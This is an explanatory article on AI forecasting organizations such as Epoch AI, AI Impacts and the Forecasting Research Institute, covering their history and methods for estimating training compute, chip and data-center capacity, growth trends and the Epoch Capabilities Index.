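# AI Forecasting Research Groups and Their Methods

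## What AI forecasting groups are and how they came about

AI forecasting groups are organizations that mainly estimate how artificial intelligence will develop and affect the world, or build the data and tools used to make such estimates. There are few of them, and the best known are the nonprofits AI Impacts, Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and the AI Futures Project, and teams of skilled forecasters, such as Samotsvety, that clients hire to answer particular questions. Banks and consultancies also forecast AI's effects on growth and jobs, but as one line of business among many.

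AI forecasting groups produce forecasts about AI, or the datasets behind them, as their main work. Other people also make predictions about AI. The heads of AI companies predict dates for advances in their own technology, which they have inside knowledge of but also need to sell. University researchers occasionally survey experts and report the range of their opinions. Pundits rarely give a probability or a deadline, so nobody can check later whether they were right.

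AI forecasting groups are not sharply separated from academia, AI developers or policy think tanks. AI Impacts ran a large survey of machine learning researchers together with academics at Yale and Oxford. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models) made of hard mathematics problems. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, still maintained in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it is neither an AI developer nor a policy think tank. He wrote that its staff might publish how many companies a rule would affect, but that Epoch makes no official policy recommendations. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, describes its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* as an illustration of what it recommends to US policymakers.

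### Why funders and governments wanted forecasts

Philanthropists had to decide whether to fund AI safety research, and governments had to weigh rules for AI, years before the AI in question existed. The right choice depends heavily on when that AI will arrive. A grant that puts students through doctorates may help if dangerous systems are twenty years away, but comes too late if they are three years away.

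Three terms recur in this discussion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, though forecasters define this more precisely in different ways, and looser definitions lead to earlier forecast dates. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AGI could arrive many years before transformative AI if firms were slow to reorganize around it. A timeline is a probability distribution over when a stated milestone will be reached. For example, a forecaster might give two points on a timeline, a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. Quoting only the median, 2045 in this case, leaves out how uncertain the forecaster is.

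AI Impacts grew out of its founders' attempt to rank philanthropic causes using structured arguments. According to AI Impacts, they turned to AI risk when they realized how little anyone had researched or documented the considerations. Epoch AI's founders also had funders in mind, and in *Announcing Epoch* they called when and how transformative AI would arrive core questions for grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. Funders are still interested in these questions. Epoch AI (2026) quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance grants at the funder Coefficient Giving: "A key crux for CG's AI grantmaking strategy is AI timelines."

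Academic departments were not doing this research. AI Impacts called it "radically neglected", and Sevilla recalled that when Epoch began, there was little public analysis of AI trends. Both groups were asking donors to help fill this gap, so their word alone is weak evidence. But in its early years, AI Impacts was so short of material that it paid the public for examples that an established field would have had in its literature. Hsu (2015) reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* that AI Impacts offered $50 to $500 for a good historical example of a technology that improved abruptly, and $20 to $100 for an example of a person who had acted to prevent a risk at least 15 years away.

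### From intelligence tournaments to AI timelines

Universities had done much more work on forecasting in general. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), this raised the question of what the word "expert" even meant. Tetlock responded by collecting predictions and scoring them.

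The US government later paid for this on a large scale. After intelligence failures, including missed warnings of the September 11 attacks, it set up the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the intelligence services. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* reports that IARPA was running a classified betting market for intelligence staff by 2010 and opened a public tournament in 2011. Five university teams spent up to four years answering hundreds of questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before a given date. IARPA dropped teams that didn't meet its standards.

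One of the five was Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which took its forecasts from volunteers all over the world. Its organizers called the most accurate volunteers superforecasters. They measured accuracy on questions from earlier tournaments, which were mostly about geopolitics and mostly settled within months.

The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, written partly by members of the project, gives as the tournament's rule for choosing a winner. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives a 70% chance to an event:

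- If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, and a 99% forecast that turns out wrong scores 0.98. Some tournaments add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score (the 70% forecast then scores 0.18), so readers need to know which version each score uses before comparing them.

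Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), the uncertainty in the event itself, so reporting *q* = *p* gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score.

Tournaments can score a forecast only once its outcome is known. A forecast about transformative AI in 2050 cannot be scored until then, and this delay is the main obstacle to applying the tournament method to AI.

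Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014, while the IARPA tournament was still running. At first they collected evidence rather than scored predictions, on questions such as how suddenly technologies improve and how much computing power would match a brain, and published it on web pages open to revision. AI Impacts soon drew on the tournaments too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, wrote *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), which takes lessons for forecasting practice from the tournaments, the academic literature and an interview with a superforecaster.

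Around 2020, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area, began producing its own forecasting research. Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and other staff at the organization, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, wrote long quantitative reports on when transformative AI might arrive. These reports gave other researchers explicit models to examine. Two of Epoch's first publications were guides to such reports.

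Epoch began with the data that models of this kind need. Its founders had gathered figures on the training compute of more than 100 machine learning models from across the field's history. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers, used to train a model. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second nonstop would take about 16,000 years to do that many, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.

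Epoch began as a volunteer project to collect data in 2021. The volunteers founded the organization in 2022, after their paper on training compute succeeded, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Epoch gives both years as its founding date, 2021 in its overview of its datasets and 2022 in Epoch AI's *For press*. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the founding to April 2022, and the seven founders announced it that June. Epoch was not legally independent until early 2025. Before then it operated under a fiscal sponsor, the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, which provided its legal status and administrative support.

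The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) followed in late 2022, with Tetlock as chief scientist. In their launch announcement, its founders called the earlier tournaments "a proof of concept, rather than a roadmap" for real decisions. They wanted methods for forecasting low-probability events, outcomes decades away, and topics too complex for a single question. They had just finished a first attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which more than 200 subject experts and skilled forecasters debated and forecast threats to humanity over the next century.

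The AI Futures Project is the youngest of the four. After leaving AI Impacts and spending a period at another research group, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI progress. OpenAI hired him a year later and restricted what he could publish. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the promised sequel. The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025.

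Since then, AI models have become forecasters too. In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. A team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks to answer such questions. In September, FRI had already introduced a dashboard in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), where several frontier models (those among the most capable at their release) estimate the probability of AI catastrophes. How far their accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to questions about catastrophes has yet to be tested.

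### Five kinds of method

Epoch AI mainly forecasts by measuring a quantity such as training compute or benchmark scores, fitting a trend to many years of data and extending it into the future. These forecasts depend on the quality of the data and, most of all, on the assumption that the trend will continue.

AI Impacts specializes in historical comparison. Its researchers estimate how often something has happened with other technologies, such as a single advance equal to decades of earlier progress, and use that frequency as a starting point for forecasting AI. The forecast then depends heavily on which past cases they count as similar.

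FRI and Samotsvety forecast by collecting people's judgments, which can be done even when there is no trend to extend and no good precedent. They ask experts or superforecasters precisely worded questions, collect probabilities with reasons, and combine them. FRI also asks for conditional forecasts, meaning the probability of an outcome if a certain policy is adopted, which are more directly useful for making decisions.

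Open Philanthropy's researchers and the AI Futures Project have relied on parameter models. The modeler writes down how AI progress depends on a handful of uncertain numbers, such as the growth of computing power or the speed at which algorithms improve, and gives each number a range. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times, calculating a date from each draw, and the spread of dates is the timeline. The AI Futures Project also writes scenarios, which are detailed narratives of one possible path. A scenario makes a forecast vivid and exposes gaps in it, but is unlikely to come true exactly as written.

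Economic models start from output, investment and labor, and calculate what happens as machines take over more tasks. Banks and consultancies produce most of these forecasts. Epoch has its own model, GATE, in which investment in AI raises automation and productivity, and the proceeds pay for more investment.

| Group | Began | People | Main product | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2014 | 1 researcher, 2 support staff (November 2026) | Surveys of AI researchers, studies of past technologies | Historical comparison |
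| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Own forecasting reports from about 2020 | A few staff authors | Reports on AI timelines | Parameter models |
| Samotsvety | About 2020 | Team of individual forecasters | Probability estimates for clients | Structured judgment |
| Epoch AI | 2022 (volunteers from 2021) | 23 listed staff (April 2026) | Databases on AI models, chips and data centers; a capability index | Measuring and extrapolating |
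| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Core team of 6 at launch | Panels of experts and superforecasters | Structured judgment |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 7 (December 2026) | *AI 2027*, *AI 2040*, an interactive timelines model | Parameter models with scenarios |

Epoch had the equivalent of nine full-time staff in early 2023 and has more than doubled its staff since. AI Impacts has shrunk. It listed four full-time staff in October 2023, and its site now lists all four as past contributors.

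The groups are also less separate than their rows in a table suggest. Cotra and Davidson sit on Epoch's board, and Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists Kokotajlo as an advisor. Tegan McCaslin, on FRI's first core team, had earlier contributed to AI Impacts. Molly Hickman, who forecasts with Samotsvety, also worked at FRI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Molly Hickman*. Some groups also use Epoch's numbers in their own work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told Epoch that his team had used Epoch's capability index to set the rate of software progress in their timelines model, and Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving often took parameter values from Epoch's reports. If Epoch's measurements were off, the error would pass into both groups' timelines, and their agreement with Epoch would not reveal it.

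## Epoch AI's data on models, chips and data centers

Epoch AI's oldest dataset is a public table of machine learning models, with columns for training compute, number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and amount of training data. Developers often leave these figures out of their papers, so Epoch estimates many of them. Newer datasets cover chips, data centers and the finances of AI companies.

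Epoch's worked example of the process is ImageGPT, a model OpenAI released in 2020 that generates images pixel by pixel.

### How a model gets in

Epoch AI includes a model in its data only if the model is reliably documented, has a component that learns, and was actually trained rather than just described in theory, according to Epoch's *Inclusion*. ImageGPT meets all three conditions. So does SNARC, a learning machine that Marvin Minsky built in the early 1950s. It has no paper of its own, but other sources confirm that it existed. Epoch excludes Minsky's thesis on the theory of such machines because it describes no trained model.

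Epoch then marks a model as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, usually shown on a recognized benchmark
- comparable historical significance
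- comparable notability of some other kind, in the judgment of Epoch's staff

Epoch AI's general description of the database, though, gives the citation threshold as 1,000, so for studying notable models, Epoch's own label for each model is safer to use than reapplying the rules. ImageGPT does not qualify on cost. OpenAI trained its largest version for about 60,000 chip-hours, which would reach the $1 million threshold only at nearly $17 per chip-hour, several times the cloud price at the time. The model would have to qualify on other grounds, such as record performance or staff discretion.

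These rules favor large models. A model can qualify on high cost alone, and the 1% rule raises the threshold whenever someone trains a more expensive model. Where a model comes in several sizes, Epoch prefers to enter the one that used the most compute. It also aims to add the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add obscure ones, so the newest data skew toward large models. Growth among notable models could therefore look faster than growth in machine learning as a whole. Coverage is also uneven over time. Of the 3,545 models in the database in June 2026, only 215 dated from before 2010.

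Epoch has narrower categories for the largest models. Its frontier models are those that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they were released, and its large-scale models are those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a threshold that some AI rules also use. A trend among frontier models describes only the largest training runs, not ordinary ones. In its plans for 2026, Epoch AI said it would put less effort into tracking models away from the frontier, which will make frontier and ordinary models harder to compare.

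### Three ways to estimate training compute

If a paper states the training compute, Epoch copies it. If not, Epoch has three methods, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out with formulas. One of them starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the number format, since chips handle 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% for large runs, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

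For the largest ImageGPT, OpenAI reported "roughly 2500 V100-days", the V100 being an Nvidia chip. This already multiplies chips by time. OpenAI didn't state the number format, so Epoch assumed 16-bit, as a large company would probably have used in 2020. At that format the V100 peaks at 125 TFLOP/s, or 125 × 10¹² operations a second. Epoch also assumed 30% utilization. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

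2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

This estimate is about a twelfth of the large-scale threshold. At 50% utilization it would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, which is not a big change. The number format can affect the estimate more. MedBERT's developers trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's specialized circuits. Epoch says these details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

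Epoch prefers to count the operations directly when it knows the model's size and the amount of data, because this takes no guess about utilization:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters are active for each token, and only those are counted.

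*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, trained a model for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10⁹ tokens in all. Epoch uses this model to test its counting. The short formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the model's 213 million parameters, but Epoch got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ by adding up the operations in each layer. Nearly all of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that turn words into lists of numbers. The computer looks these up without doing arithmetic on them, so the short formula overestimates the total by almost 40%. The formula is more accurate for much larger models, where such tables are usually a small share of the parameters.

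Epoch's estimates of training compute count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Recent chips can perform about twice as many operations in the same time with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so some of the measured growth in training compute comes from developers switching to lower precision.

Epoch's remaining method is for models whose developers disclose almost nothing. It works backward from benchmark scores:

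1. Collect models with known training compute and their scores on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the secretive model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Check the result by leaving some scores out, and combine it with anything known about the developer's hardware.

In its simplest form, the curve is *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*))), where *s* is the score between 0 and 1, *x* is the logarithm (base 10) of compute, *m* is the midpoint and *k* is the steepness. Solving for compute gives *x* = *m* + (1/*k*) ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The compute estimate is therefore more sensitive to small changes in score near the top of a benchmark. With *k* = 2, a rise in score from 50% to 55% implies 1.3 times as much compute, but a rise from 90% to 95% implies 2.4 times as much. Combining many benchmarks helps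 because a model will not be near the top score on all of them.

A more basic problem is that a developer with better algorithms gets a higher score from the same compute, so this method would overestimate its compute. When estimating compute for leading language models of 2024, Epoch tried to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Epoch also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimated points already follow the fitted curve and would make the relationship look tighter than it is. The database records the method behind each estimate, so researchers can filter out the ones made this way.

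### How much the errors matter

Epoch labels each record by its uncertainty. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% intervals, meaning that the true value should fall inside the range nine times out of ten. For an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP they work out as follows, with the error also converted into time at a growth rate of five times a year:

| Label | Possible error either way | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Error as months of growth |
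|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| Likely | 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 17 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ | 26 |

Epoch still labels an estimate Confident if it only has to guess utilization. An unknown number format, as in Epoch's example of MedBERT, can lower a record's label to Likely. GPT-4 is Speculative because OpenAI published neither its hardware nor its training time, so Epoch had to infer both roughly from secondhand reports. Each record has a single label for training compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three, so a Speculative record may have a fairly good compute estimate but a poor guess at dataset size.

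With errors this large, it makes little sense to rank two Speculative models by compute. A trend fitted to many models is much more reliable, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. The standard error of a fitted growth rate, in powers of ten per year, is about σ/(√*n* × *s*), where σ is the typical error of one estimate in powers of ten, *n* is the number of models and *s* is the standard deviation of their release dates in years.

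Suppose compute really grows fivefold a year, and Epoch has estimated 100 models spread evenly over six years, all labeled Likely. Then σ is about 0.61 and *s* about 1.73, so the standard error is 0.035. The 90% interval for the annual growth factor is 4.4 to 5.7. With only two models, one at each end of the six years, it would be 2.9 to 8.6. Real models also differ in size for reasons other than estimation error, which widens the interval. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates that compute grew about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six.

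This cancellation works only if the errors are independent. If every estimate were three times too high, the level would be wrong but the growth rate would still be right. But if the estimates were accurate at the start of the six years and drifted to three times too high by the end, measured growth would be six times a year instead of five, and adding more models wouldn't fix it. Such a drift could happen if developers became more secretive and Epoch's assumptions about them went out of date.

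### Chips and the companies that use them

Epoch now tracks the chips needed for training runs in separate datasets. One lists the speed and power use of each type of chip. In another, Epoch estimates how many of each type their makers sell, using financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates because exact sales figures are rarely public. Each central estimate comes with a 5th and a 95th percentile.

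Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chip counts alone can understate growth in computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the TPU chips it makes for Google than in the second quarter, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. When Epoch launched the sales data in January 2026, the world total exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of computing capacity since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

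Chip sales do not show which AI developer uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch therefore bases its estimate for OpenAI on electricity. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia sold that year, allowing for a short delay before the chips went into service, and divides the power by what each type draws (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI, 2026). It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

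Epoch checked its power-based estimate against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at market rental prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the power-based estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power implies 384,000 H100-equivalents and spending implies 506,000.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI's main source for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch widened its error range because OpenAI, as a competitor, has reason to skew the figure. That figure is about three quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing during 2025. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper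 chips. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

Epoch also collects data on AI companies' revenue, funding, valuations, staff numbers, product use and compute spending, as described in *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub*. Many of these figures depend on the accuracy of press reports. Epoch breaks down spending in detail only for Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. For Anthropic, it relied on reporting by the technology news outlet The Information, whose 2025 figures included Anthropic's own "optimistic" projections.

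### Finding data centers from above

The largest data centers are hard to hide. Epoch finds them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then buys sharper images of them. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has cooling units on or around the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Building and air-quality permits, which local governments often publish, give the planned number of buildings and the size of the generators.

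Cooling is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then gives the power available to computing equipment (IT power):

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

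The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get from power to chips, Epoch uses:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the rest of the server and the other equipment in the building. If Epoch doesn't know which chips a data center contains, it infers the type from what the owner was buying about one quarter earlier. In its estimate for OpenAI, a GB200, one of Nvidia's more recent chips, needs about 2,090 watts with all overheads and counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so 100 megawatts of IT power would run about 48,000 GB200s, or 121,000 H100-equivalents.

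For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used the model to calculate 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow in a permit for the site converts to about 212 megawatts. In less direct checks elsewhere, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch had adjusted it using the same kind of data. Epoch's further analysis suggests that four out of five estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

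The largest error Epoch describes occurred when staff looked at an image of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model then returned 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Such mistakes are easier to catch with several sources. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Outsiders can check the formulas more easily than how Epoch reads the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its method but does not detail how to analyze the images.

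Epoch also estimates each site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, regardless of the chips or the year. The cost estimate is therefore not separate evidence, and any error in the power figure causes a proportional error in the cost.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that the dataset covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch often misses data centers under 100 megawatts, and it cannot use its cooling model on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. It also cannot tell from a photograph who is renting the chips inside a data center.

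### Growth rates in late 2026

Epoch published several new growth rates in the autumn of 2026. In November, Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reported that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published the same day, estimated growth in the capacity to run AI agents. The table lists these rates with Epoch's others.

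| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 5 months | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity for agentic inference | 4.6 times | 5 months | One year, published November 2026 | Li |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 6 months | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | You |
| Computing power of the largest data center | 3.3 times | 7 months | Since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
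| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3 times | 7 months | Since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | 8 months | Published November 2026 | You |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |

Inference means running a finished model, and agentic inference means running it as an agent through long tasks with many steps. For each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored record of the task from memory, so memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. In November 2026, Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as computing power. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power, the basis of the H100-equivalent, grew 2.6 times. Over three years, growth of 2.6 times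 a year would multiply capacity by 18, and growth of 4.6 times would multiply it by 97, so the choice of measure greatly affects forecasts of how many AI agents the world could run. One year of data is weak evidence for either projection.

The growth rates for total and newly sold chips, 3.3 and 2.5 times a year, also differ because they cover different periods. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and this lifted the total for some time afterward. If additions keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in the total will slow toward the same rate. Epoch AI sees some sign that additions have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. It may also be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in the sales figures.

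The leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so their share has risen. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, and was about 12% of the world total at the end of 2025. If it kept quadrupling each year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, OpenAI would be using every AI chip in the world in less than five years. Before then, either its growth has to slow or the supply of chips has to grow faster. A forecast that extends a developer's past growth into the 2030s should allow for this limit.

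### What training compute leaves out

Final training runs take up only part of a developer's computing power. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and half for inference, and Epoch had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The model database records training compute for individual models, so it leaves out the compute used for the experiments that produced them and any compute used after release. A reasoning model, for instance, can often score higher when it runs longer on each problem, though its training compute stays the same.

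Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training, and its compute is harder to count than that of pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a fixed body of text, and the formula with the factor of 6 works well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and developers may discard many attempts without training on them. An outsider would need to know the number and length of the attempts, which developers seldom publish. Epoch also records finetuning, meaning further training of a finished model, in a separate column. It often relies on the developer's own description to decide what counts, so two developers who did the same work but described it differently could end up with different totals.

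Secrecy affects all of these estimates and makes slower growth hard to tell apart from missing data. Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch lists, came out in July 2025. If the record had kept growing fivefold each year, someone would have trained a model with about ten times as much compute by December 2026. If no such model appears in the database, developers may have shifted their compute elsewhere, or one of them may have trained it without saying how. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute. Anthropic has published a first set of its own figures. If its competitors did the same, Epoch could replace some of its least certain estimates with reported numbers.

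## Measuring AI capability and extending the trend

Training compute is an input to a model and doesn't directly measure what the model can do. To extend a trend in capability, forecasters need a measure that works for both the weak models of past years and the strong ones still to come, but no single benchmark covers that range.

A benchmark can rank only the models that score between its floor and its ceiling. As Epoch AI points out, it can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one if both score 0%, or a good model from a far better one if both score 100%. Models are improving so quickly that they don't stay between these limits for long. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), most recent benchmarks saturate within one to two years, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them. Scores rise even on benchmarks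 designed to be very hard. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, had risen from 13.4% to 44.7%.

Scores on a single benchmark can also mislead before the benchmark saturates. Even if the underlying progress is steady, scores stay flat while models are too weak for the benchmark, climb steeply in the middle and flatten again near the top. Extending the steep part in a straight line would soon give predicted scores above 100%.

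### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's answer is to join many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If some models took benchmarks 1 and 2, and others took 2 and 3, the shared benchmark makes all of them comparable. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Its central formula is:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

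Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in ECI points, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability around that point.

Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

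| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The formula gives 2 ln(4)/α for the last row. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models that are both close to 145, but a model at 165 would score nearly 100% on it. WeirdML is poor at separating models of similar capability, but it stays useful for longer as models improve.

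A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. For the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out release dates and training compute, so the steady rise they found over time was not built into the method.

The formula depends only on α(C − D), which leaves the scale undetermined. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C.

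### The change to a Bayesian fit

Until November 2026, Epoch fitted the index by looking for the single best set of values, and measured uncertainty by bootstrapping (refitting the index to many resampled versions of the data). It now uses a Bayesian fit, which starts with wide, flat ranges for capability and difficulty and calculates which combinations of values are plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is now the mean of its plausible values, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the formula and the other assumptions are right, there is a 90% chance that the model's true position lies in that interval.

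*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) states that the change gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Each plausible combination of values includes one for every model, so the share of combinations in which one model beats another is the probability that it is more capable. Separate intervals are harder to use for this. Under the older method, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9), and the overlap leaves it unclear which was ahead.

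The two fixed models have no interval, although Epoch doesn't know their capability exactly. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them, so uncertainty about the fixed models is included in the other models' figures.

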